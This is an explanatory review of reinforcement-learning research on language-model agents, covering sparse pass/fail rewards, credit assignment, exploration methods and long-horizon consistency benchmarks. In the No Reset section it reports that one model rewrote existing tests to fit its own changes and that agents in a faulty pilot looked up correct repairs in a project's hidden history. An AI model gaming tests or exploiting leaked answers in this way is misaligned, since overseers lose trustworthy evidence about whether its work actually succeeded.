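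| Success rate | Mixed group, 8 attempts | Mixed group, 32 attempts | Bits per score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 90% | over 99.9% | 0.81 |
| 5% | 34% | 81% | 0.29 |
| 1% | 8% | 28% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01 |

Larger groups help because they are more likely to be mixed, with both successes and failures. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, suggest estimating the success rate on the hardest tasks and choosing the group size to match. For an 80% chance of a mixed group, the agent needs about 32 attempts at a task it solves 5% of the time, 160 at one it solves 1% of the time, and 1,600 at one it solves 0.1% of the time. These numbers are practical if an attempt takes a minute on a computer, but not if it takes a week.

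The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but in practice they come from the same policy and share its blind spots. If the policy never looks at how the payment service repeats its requests, p is close to zero and no practical group is large enough. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems an agent could learn the most from are the ones that produce no signal, so the agent needs outside help before it can learn from the scores.

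### Which actions get the credit

When a group of attempts includes both successes and failures, the training program can compare them to get some information about individual actions. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) work out that GRPO strengthens any feature of an attempt that appears in a larger share of the successes than of the failures, and weakens it if the reverse is true.

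In the earlier example, two of the eight attempts fixed the double charge. Both began by reproducing the bug, as did one of the six failures, so training strengthened that opening. Suppose one of the two successes and three of the six failures also took a detour through the shipping code. The detour appears in half of the successes and half of the failures, so the advantages cancel out and the update neither strengthens nor weakens it. A method that only imitated the successful attempts would have learned to take the detour half the time.

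This comparison needs a lot of data. Identifying one decisive action among 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, so even a perfectly designed series of experiments would need at least eight pass/fail scores. Training is much less efficient because the attempts differ in many ways at once. On hard tasks, a single lucky attempt can also dominate the update. If one attempt in 32 succeeds, its advantage is +5.57 and each failure's is only −0.18, so training strongly reinforces everything the agent happened to do on that attempt.

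### Ord's argument from information

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that this shortage of information will shape what AI can learn. His argument has four steps.

1. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, so every token is a lesson. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. Much of that is predictable from the preceding text, so for most of its training a model gains about 3 bits per token.
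2. In reinforcement learning, a pass/fail score provides at most 1 bit, and the model has to generate a whole episode to get it.
3. Episodes are long. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each competition problem, which comes to less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. An agent doing a task that takes a person an hour or two might generate a million tokens for the same 1 bit.
4. An hour of reinforcement learning therefore offers a model between a thousand and a million times less information than an hour of pre-training. Ord expects the gains to be deep but narrow, concentrated in the skills that developers train directly.

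To support the last step, Ord contrasts two periods in AI. Pre-training on text about everything gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 abilities their makers had not planned or even noticed before release. DeepMind's earlier game-playing systems learned by reinforcement and became superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made another harder to learn.

Ord presents the narrowness as a best guess and gives several reasons for caution. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. A score for partial success could provide more than 1 bit, though perhaps only a few useful bits. Some bits are also worth more than others, since it is nearly always useful to learn whether a task succeeded but not to learn the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website.

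The last of these caveats weakens the argument most. A general habit, such as checking an answer before submitting it, might take very few bits to learn and help with almost every task. So although the arithmetic shows that scores are scarce, what an agent learns from them may still be broadly useful.

### The replies to Ord

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* is about computing power rather than information. Its main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Giving the model 100 times more computing power while it answered raised its score on competition mathematics from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training. Early gains took little computing power because developers had started with very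 little reinforcement learning. In November 2025, however, Ord expected only another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before the cost became prohibitive.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to this second argument but does not address the count of bits. It agrees that extra computing power is often better spent on answering than on training, at least for tasks the model can already solve that way. But it considers the 10,000-fold figure unreliable, because Ord read it from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. Better algorithms can also change how quickly performance improves with computing power. In one study, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO for each increase in computing power, though at a much smaller scale than o1. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold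 each year, so long answers that are expensive today may soon be cheap.

Later results also count against a pessimistic reading. In 2026 OpenAI's models solved open problems in fields from geometry to cryptography, so the scarcity of bits has not prevented models from developing deep skills. However, Ord expected deep skills wherever developers could train for them directly, and mathematics is the clearest such field. These results are much weaker evidence that the skills transfer to work that nobody can check.

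A training run described by Pu and colleagues shows that an agent can improve substantially from very little information. Their agent made 2,880 attempts in each of 90 rounds, or 259,200 in total. Each attempt's score carried at most 1 bit, so all the scores together contained at most about 32 kilobytes of information, roughly the size of a short text document. Yet the agent's average success rate on new tasks rose from 32% to 83%. One possible explanation is that the model already had most of the necessary skill and only learned from the scores which parts to use.

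### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether this explanation holds in general. The dispute took its current form with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries.

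Suppose a base model (the model before this training) solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. With one try per problem, the average success rate rises from 5% to 45%. With 128 tries per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few tries, but the base models overtook them with more tries. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models could solve.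 Each model had solved 25 of these problems, and the base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them, compared with 23 for the trained model.

They concluded that current training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, while it stops finding some rare ones. But they thought that longer training and tasks with many rounds of interaction might change this.

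The first replies tested longer training. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, one of them, ProRL (2025), argues that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even after very many tries. Later results support both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each, the base model solved all 29. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped. Accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, which they consider a modest but real gain in reasoning.

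The question is hard to settle with ordinary language models because nobody knows exactly what they saw in pre-training. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore built an artificial world with known rules. Each letter can expand into a string of letters, and the task is to shrink a long string back to a single letter. They trained a model from scratch on individual steps, such as replacing "dff" with "b", and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. On harder problems, the step-by-step solution exceeded the model's 256-token limit.

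The model learned to combine several steps into one. If "ae" shrinks to "c" and "bc" shrinks to "a", then "bae" can go straight to "a". These shortcuts became more common than single steps about 12,500 rounds into training, and they let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 tries per problem, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16 tries. A version that learned by imitating its own successful attempts improved faster at first but then levelled off, because it also copied many invalid shortcuts from those attempts. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, showed a similar effect when it learned to simplify logic circuits.

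This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can create something new, though the new shortcuts consist of steps the model already knew. Training also included many easier problems, which gave the model its early successes. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned to reason forwards from the given facts, backwards from the goal, or both. Reinforcement learning then extended these skills from problems with two to five steps to problems with six to nine. But models that knew only one direction did not learn the other, and their accuracy stopped improving at about 50% or 60%.

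The newest evidence suggests that much of the improvement from training comes from a few choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a small base model with its trained version on 120 competition problems. Training had raised the success rate on a single try from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet the combination reached 18.4%, recovering 90% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, was enough to raise its success rate to 13.2%.

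Changing a few tokens can still have large effects, since everything that follows depends on them. The combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. With 256 tries per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The trained model's accuracy therefore did not require its loss of variety. The method has to run both models at every token, so the researchers used it to study training and don't propose it as a practical replacement.

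Reinforcement learning seems mainly to make existing skills reliable, but it can also build new procedures from known parts if training is long enough and includes problems of intermediate difficulty. The language models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, so the balance between these two effects may differ in the largest models of 2026. The distinction matters less to a customer who can't check the results, for whom an improvement from one success in ten to nine in ten is as useful as a new ability.

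### More attempts with the same score

Pu and colleagues argue that pass/fail scores can be enough to train agents even on long interactive tasks, and that earlier failures came from using too few attempts. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, in AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps and about a hundred users. The agent writes and runs code over dozens of turns, and hidden tests check whether the apps ended up in the right state. An attempt that passes only some of the tests scores zero.

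Earlier researchers had used groups of eight or fewer and found that the hardest tasks harmed training. Pu and colleagues used groups of 32 and kept the hardest tasks. They also tried to prevent what they call policy drift, in which repeated practice on a small set of tasks makes the agent's attempts more and more alike. To do this, they used each batch of attempts for only one update and penalized the model slightly for moving away from its starting point.

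In February 2026, the agent took first place on the AppWorld leaderboard by completing 86.9% of the standard test tasks. It also completed 67.6% of a harder set that included unfamiliar apps. The next best trained agent in the comparison scored 75.2% and 58.5%. Groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten rounds, and the hardest tasks kept producing mixed results long after the agent had mastered the easy ones.

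To find out which choices mattered, the researchers retrained the agent several times with one thing changed.

| Change | Effect on success rate, in points |
|---|---:|
| Use each batch of attempts for two updates | −17.4 |
| Make 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| Remove the penalty for moving away from the starting model | −7.0 |
| Leave out the hardest tasks | −6.0 |
| Give long attempts less weight per token | −5.4 |
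| Give partial credit for passing some tests | −1.8 |

These results support the case for more attempts, but the agent with groups of eight had a quarter as much practice overall, so the group size alone may not explain its lower score. Each variant was also trained only once, and a difference of 1.8 points could easily be chance. Partial credit was unnecessary in this experiment, but the results don't show that it does harm.

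The same principles also worked for repairing real software, raising Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from open-source projects. Because these attempts took much more computing power, the researchers limited them to 16 per task. They also gave a small negative score to attempts that produced no repair to test.

Pu and colleagues also claim that their AppWorld agent gained abilities that the base model cannot match with repeated tries. The agent scored 86.9% on a single try, while the base model scored 58.9% with the best of four. But in the study by Yue and colleagues, base models overtook trained ones at tens or hundreds of tries, so a comparison with only four does not settle the dispute.

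The method also depends on conditions that are rare in open-ended work. The base model already succeeded at a fair share of the tasks. The simulation could also restore the same starting point as often as necessary, which let the agent attempt each training task 2,880 times over the whole run. A company can't restart a contract negotiation thousands of times to compare the outcomes.

### Feedback inside the episode

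Other researchers try to learn more from each attempt. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the model itself to estimate which actions mattered. After a successful attempt, the training program shows the model how the attempt ended and calculates how likely the model would be to choose each action given that ending. It then divides each action's probability by the average for the whole attempt. If an action's probability is 0.6 and the average is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the action gets extra credit. The program adds this credit to the ordinary GRPO advantage, so the final result still counts.

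With a model of 7 billion parameters, the method raised the success rate from 66.1% to 73.8% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the rate rose from 77.6% to 91.4%, and to 96.9% when the program also spread credit to neighbouring steps. These are large gains from the same final score. But an action can look sensible in hindsight without having caused the success. And because the method multiplies the ratio by the reward, a failed attempt with a reward of zero gets no hindsight credit, so the method cannot help an agent reach its first success.

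*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by adding reflection. The agent makes an attempt and sees what happened. If the result was poor, it writes a short note on what to change and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, training teaches the model to produce that improved attempt directly, without writing a note first.

The researchers tested this on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, without telling the agents the rules. They gave ordinary reinforcement learning ten attempts per task and the new method five first attempts and five second attempts, so that both used similar computing power. Qwen3-4B's average reward was 0.06 with ordinary training and 0.87 with reflection, while Olmo-3-7B's increased only from 0.04 to 0.20. On questions that required searching several documents, where ordinary training already gave more informative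 rewards, the gains were at most 11 points. Reflection is evidently most valuable when the agent has to discover how its surroundings work, but the difference between the models suggests that its value also depends on how well the agent can diagnose its own mistakes.

AI companies use richer feedback in commercial products too. The coding company Cursor released its model Composer 2.5 in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that an episode can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so it is hard to discourage a small mistake with one final score. For example, an agent might try to use a tool that doesn't exist, get an error message, and then make hundreds of correct tool calls. The mistake has almost no effect on the result, so the final reward does little to correct it.

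Cursor addresses this by adding a hint where the mistake happened, such as a reminder of the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the unavailable tool and more likely to choose an available one. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint, but only for that turn. The usual reward still applies to the whole episode. Cursor used such hints for coding style and communication as well as tool errors.

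Cursor gives no figure for the effect of the hints alone, and it also changed several other things, including using 25 times more synthetic tasks than for the previous model. The method still directly addresses Ord's point about scarce information, since a sentence of advice can contain much more information than a pass or a fail. It works best for mistakes that someone can recognize where they occur. A hint is harder to write for an early design decision that causes trouble only hours later, because someone first has to trace the trouble back to that decision.

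### The cost of exploration

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for succeeding on the current attempt, which discourages it from using that attempt to gather information. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three linked attempts at each task and writes a reflection after each failure. If a later attempt succeeds, part of the reward goes back to the earlier ones. A failed first attempt can therefore earn credit if it revealed something useful.

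The conference version, *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026), reports try-by-try results for LaMer and for ordinary methods that used the same number of attempts in training. In Minesweeper, where a player must uncover squares to learn where the mines are, LaMer solved 44.1% of the games on the first try and 74.4% within three. The best ordinary method started higher, at 52.0%, but reached only 55.1%. In WebShop, LaMer was also worse on the first try and better after three. On two kinds of household chores not in the training set, LaMer succeeded 81.0% and 50.2% of the time, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

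Even when exploration worked, it made training two to three times slower, because linked attempts have to run one after another. In use, the agent also needs to be able to return to the same starting point and try again. This is possible for a developer working on a copy of the code, but an agent dealing with a real customer may get only one try. On the first try, LaMer was weaker on two of the three main tasks.

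Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* that exploration is the main bottleneck when a language model faces an unfamiliar kind of task. A model with billions of parameters has to write out its thoughts just to move one square on a grid. Their method, SCOUT, uses tiny neural networks for the early trial and error. These have about 10,000 parameters and can practise very quickly on an ordinary processor. The researchers turn the networks' best attempts into text, train the language model to imitate them, and then continue its training with reinforcement learning.

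On six kinds of puzzles and games, a language model with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.86 with SCOUT and 0.38 with reinforcement learning alone. On one version of the Rubik's Cube task, SCOUT took 9.6 hours of GPU time, while reinforcement learning alone took 24. On Sudoku, reinforcement learning alone reached a success rate of only 6%. With SCOUT, the model first reached 29% through imitation, and reinforcement learning then built on those successes to raise the rate to 97%.

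The tiny networks didn't have to be very good either. In one test, the researchers stopped training them early, when they solved 55% of the Sudoku puzzles, and the language model that learned from them still reached 98%. An imperfect guide can be enough if it produces some successes and the final score is reliable.

SCOUT can explore with little computation because its tasks have a compact description, a short list of possible moves and a fast simulator. A sales negotiation or an office reorganization has none of these, so a tiny network would have nothing to train on.

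## Staying consistent over long stretches of work

An agent that can do every part of a job may still fail at the whole job. Suppose the online shop asks its agent to replace the payment system, which takes thousands of actions. Early on, the developer mentions that refunds must go back to the original card. The agent follows this rule while it works on refunds, but two days later it tidies some shared code and breaks the rule. None of the steps was difficult, but the agent lost track of a constraint.

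Long-horizon consistency is the ability to keep goals, constraints and facts straight across many steps, which is different from the ability to solve one hard problem. An agent looking for a proof needs only one attempt to work, while an agent that keeps a company's accounts needs no brilliant ideas but has to get nearly every entry right. A large context window, which lets a model take in more text at once, can keep a developer's earlier remark about refunds available, but the agent still has to apply it at the right moment and notice if a later message replaces it.

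### How small errors add up

There is a simple argument that long jobs must be hard. Suppose each step goes right with probability p, errors are independent of each other, and a single error ruins the job. The chance of finishing n steps is then

P = pⁿ

At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes 100 steps only 37% of the time, and its chances fall below one half after 69 steps. If the agent catches and repairs a share c of its errors, the formula becomes

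P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

The table uses 99% reliability per step throughout. If the agent repairs nine in ten errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an unrepaired error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90%.

| Steps | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 37% |

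Repairing 90% of errors therefore helps exactly as much as making 90% fewer. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent and that an unrepaired error always causes the task to fail, and neither assumption is quite true of real agents.

### Errors come in bursts

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied Traverse, their dataset of 2,518 recorded runs of agents repairing software, carrying out tasks in a command-line terminal, and analysing biological data. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run and labelled every step of the software and terminal runs as correct or incorrect. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from a solution.

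Errors were much more likely after a wrong step than after a correct one. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software work and 5.3% in terminal tasks. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%.

At a given average error rate, an agent is more likely to finish without mistakes if its errors come in bursts. With the software figures, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, 25% of 28-step runs (the average length) would be free of mistakes, but because they come in bursts, the figure is 43%. Some of this clustering probably comes from hard tasks and weak models, which produce runs full of errors, rather than from one error causing the next.

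Agents also recovered from some errors, solving the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. At that recovery rate, an agent's success rate on the 100-step job would rise from 37%, the share of runs with no errors, to about 56%, which is still far below 90%.

Recovery from mistakes depended heavily on the kind of work. In software repair, the agents' reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem and a passing test confirmed the repair. In terminal tasks, the agents usually noticed that something had gone wrong but solved only 19%. They had no similar way to check whether a fix had worked. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. This is plausible, but the two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty and other ways, so the comparison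 can't isolate the effect of feedback.

When nothing visibly broke, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven. In 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so someone who checked only that step would have seen no problem.

Other AI models were poor at finding the mistakes too. The best of six leading models identified the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on the annotators' labels, and it did better than the much larger models. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of terminal tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repair.

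### Up to forty tasks in one session

Developers usually reset an agent between tasks, both in training and in testing, but an assistant at work carries its conversation, notes and files from one task to the next. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) removed the resets from two existing tests to examine how this carryover affects agents.

The first test, GAIA2, gives an agent a simulated phone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. The agent did up to 20 of these tasks in one session without resets. The second, SWE-Bench Pro, consists of reported problems in real software projects, and the agent did up to 40 of them in a session. The researchers kept the original tasks and scoring so they could compare each result with the same task in a fresh session. They also arranged the phone tasks so that doing one properly never made a later one impossible.

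Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 fell an average of 1.7 and 0.3 points below their usual scores, while DeepSeek v4 Pro fell 5.9 points. The three models had been almost equally good at the software problems in fresh sessions, so ordinary tests would not have revealed this difference.

The models also became less consistent, even though their averages stayed steady. The researchers ran each software session three times and counted how often a model solved the same problem in all three.

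| Model | Average success, fresh sessions | Average success, one long session | Solved in all 3 runs, fresh sessions | Solved in all 3 runs, one long session |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | 53.6% | 44.5% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4% | 44.3% | 41.2% | 30.5% |

GPT-5.4's average barely changed, but the share of problems it solved every time fell by 7.6 points. This share fell in eight of the nine pairings of three models with three sets of tasks. The share of tasks that a model solved at least once hardly changed, so the models could still do the work, but less reliably. These figures have no reported margins of error, and some of the smaller drops may be chance.

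In one session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed in the agent's home folder, and the agent reused it in later tasks, although it would silently leave people out of any address book with more than 130 contacts. Across 1,574 runs in which agents used scripts to page through records, those with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for those that checked they had fetched everything. This comparison doesn't adjust for the model or the task, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

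Reusing earlier work can help agents, as accumulated experience did on EdgeBench. It also saved effort in the long sessions, where all three models wrote 20% to 60% less text per task and, on the software problems, looked at about a quarter to a third fewer files. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could safely do this because they were already familiar with the code. DeepSeek v4 Pro made broad changes early and then rewrote existing tests to fit them. It made 542 edits to existing tests in the long sessions, compared with 56 in fresh ones.

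### Why a larger context window made accuracy worse

One possible explanation is that the agents needed to remember more. In the main experiment, they had a context window of 200,000 tokens, and the software summarized older parts of the session when the window was nearly full. Froger and colleagues repeated the software sessions with a window of one million tokens, which could hold almost the entire history.

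Every model got worse, with GPT-5.4 now losing 4.3 points compared with fresh sessions, Opus 4.6 losing 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro losing 15.1. Information missing from the summaries therefore cannot have been the main problem.

There are two likely reasons. First, models tend to use information less well as the text around it grows, even when all of it is still available. By the end of a session, the agent had up to 900,000 tokens of history, mostly about bugs it had already dealt with. Second, agents put less effort into each task as the history grew. Summaries partly reversed this. In the two tasks before a summary, DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote 29% as much as in a fresh session, compared with 46% as much in the two tasks after it. Its success rate didn't clearly improve, however. The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

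With a very small context window of 32,000 tokens, the models' scores on the phone tasks fell by 2 to 12 points even in fresh sessions, because the software had to summarize during a single task.

On EdgeBench, by contrast, a million-token window helped, probably because each run had only one task, so most of the history was relevant. In a long session of separate tasks, the agent also has to work out which parts of its history to ignore.

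### Training without resets

Froger and colleagues then trained a small model, Muse Glimmer-30B, to work in long sessions. Each training example began with a saved session of about 100,000 tokens. Only about a quarter of the tasks in it had succeeded, so the agent started with a history that contained many mistakes. It then did six more tasks without a reset, and the training program compared eight such continuations, much as GRPO compares attempts at a single task.

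The reward for each task also depended on what happened afterwards:

Rᵢ = 0.85 rᵢ + 0.15 r̄

Here rᵢ is the score for task i, which mostly depends on whether the task succeeded, and r̄ is the average score on the later tasks in the same continuation. If the agent completes its second task with a careless script that ruins two of the four tasks that follow, the second task earns about 0.925 instead of 1. This modest attempt at credit assignment across tasks added only a small gain.

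The model improved more when it practised phone tasks after a long history than when it practised the same tasks in fresh sessions. Over the whole of training, its average reward rose from 0.232 to 0.443 after a long history, but only from 0.537 to 0.555 in fresh sessions. Adding the long history made tasks that the model could learn little more from in isolation useful for training again.

The researchers tested the result on the software problems, although this training had included only phone tasks.

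| Training | Fresh sessions | One long session | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row, no long history | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
| Six tasks in a row after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

Ordinary training on single tasks did not help in long sessions, while the full method cut the gap to 6.0 points. Most of the improvement came from practising with a long history. Practising several tasks in a row added less than a point here, though it made the agent's work more concise. The fully trained agent also kept checking its work in long sessions, spending an average of 2.7 turns per task on running tests, compared with about 1.1 before training.

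This is good evidence that agents can learn to manage a long history, and that training with constant resets doesn't teach them to. But the researchers tried the method on only one model, which started with a 20-point gap. It may help much less with a model such as Opus 4.6, whose gap was small.

Agents that carry what they learn from one task to the next can also retain unwanted lessons. In a pilot run with a faulty setup, agents discovered that they could look up the correct repairs in a project's hidden history. By the third task, they were solving everything. The problem never appeared in fresh sessions because each reset erased the discovery.

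### Long jobs on an ordinary computer

Each of the 108 tasks in XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) is a single connected job, unlike the bugs in *No Reset*, which were separate tasks that shared a session. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a guide, matching email receipts to bank charges, and finding an employee's details in an earlier report. A new email may change the requirements while the agent works.

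The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models in this comparison completed any task that takes more than 163 minutes. Stronger models have been released since these tests in June 2026, so the pattern is now more informative than the exact rates.

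These results also show why the simple formula for compounding errors can mislead. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. If an agent passed each one independently 54.8% of the time, it would complete about one task in ten million. It actually completed one in five, so successes and failures must cluster heavily by task.

XLANG Lab's researchers identified five kinds of failure, three of which are failures of consistency:

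- Agents missed or dropped information. In a purchasing task, new chat messages changed the rules while the agent was working, and it carried on with the old ones.
- They forgot details that they had collected early in the task, such as the exact figures for an expense claim.
- They submitted work without checking it, or noticed a problem and didn't change their plan.
- They acted on an outdated view of the screen, for example by clicking where a moving pop-up had been a moment earlier.
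- They lacked specialist knowledge, and produced engineering models that looked reasonable but had the wrong dimensions.

Longer tasks give each of these problems more chances to occur, so memory alone doesn't explain the drop to zero on the longest tasks. Agents also devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from mistakes and repairing them, so they missed most of the possible benefit of repair.

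Factors other than length also made tasks difficult. Of the tasks that people could finish within half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents.

### A year of running a company

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency over a much longer simulated period. It built on Vending-Bench, an earlier simulation of a vending-machine business, and put agents in charge of a startup for a year. The agent begins with $200,000, accepts contracts, assigns eight employees to them and pays salaries that rise over time. About a third of the clients are dishonest. After the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work at least triples, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet.

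The agent has to learn from its own failures which clients to avoid. It sees only the last 20 turns of its history, so it must write their names in a notes file or risk repeating those failures.

The researchers ran 12 models three times each, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. They linked 47% of the bankruptcies to dishonest clients. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 each finished with more than $1 million on average. Seven of the other models finished with less than they had started with. Three runs per model is too few for a precise ranking, but the differences were large.

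Use of the notes file was the best predictor of success. Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run, while in two-thirds of all runs, models never recorded a client to avoid. The correlation may not be causal, since a model that keeps good notes is probably better at other things too.

Some agents wrote down the right rule and then broke it. On turn 7 of one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that it should take one task at a time and first check that it could meet the deadline. On turn 8 it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them. Sonnet averaged about seven active tasks at once, and two of its three runs ended in bankruptcy. Grok 4.20 correctly noted that it was running out of money, and then accepted a contract from a client whose previous jobs had all failed. Even Opus 4.6 once took work from a client on its own blacklist.

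More context helped only up to a point here too. Of four models tested with longer histories, three did best with 30 turns and declined sharply with more, while GPT-5.4 did best with the original 20. In both *YC-Bench* and *No Reset*, agents had the relevant information and failed to act on it, so better memory alone cannot fix the problem.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The strongest evidence against pessimism comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR times people on a large set of tasks, fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

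METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about one hour.

This is a serious reply to the compounding argument. If a model fails at a constant rate per hour of human work, raising its horizon from 1 hour to 27 means cutting its rate of unrepaired errors by a factor of 27. Models did this in about 20 months. The 99% in the example can therefore change as models improve, and agents may routinely do jobs that were out of reach a year earlier.

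According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 27-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works, which is usually much less. It does not mean that an agent can take over any job for 27 hours. Difficulty is measured by how long the task takes skilled people who are new to the project, like a contractor on the first day, and an employee who knows the code might finish far sooner. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and are scored automatically, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

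The horizon also depends on the success rate chosen. If failures occurred at a constant rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 9 hours and a 99% horizon of 23 minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

Real failures tend to be concentrated in certain tasks. Among tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of just over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task. A company that knows which tasks its agent always completes can rely on it for those. Knowing this in advance is much harder for a new kind of task, and without a verifier the company may not find out afterwards.

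METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems in a row as one long task, since many copies of an agent could divide them up. By that rule, the sessions in *No Reset* were series of short tasks. A model's time horizon could therefore keep rising even if the model still lost consistency over a long session.

The November update included some work that is harder to score, and the models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI abilities, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

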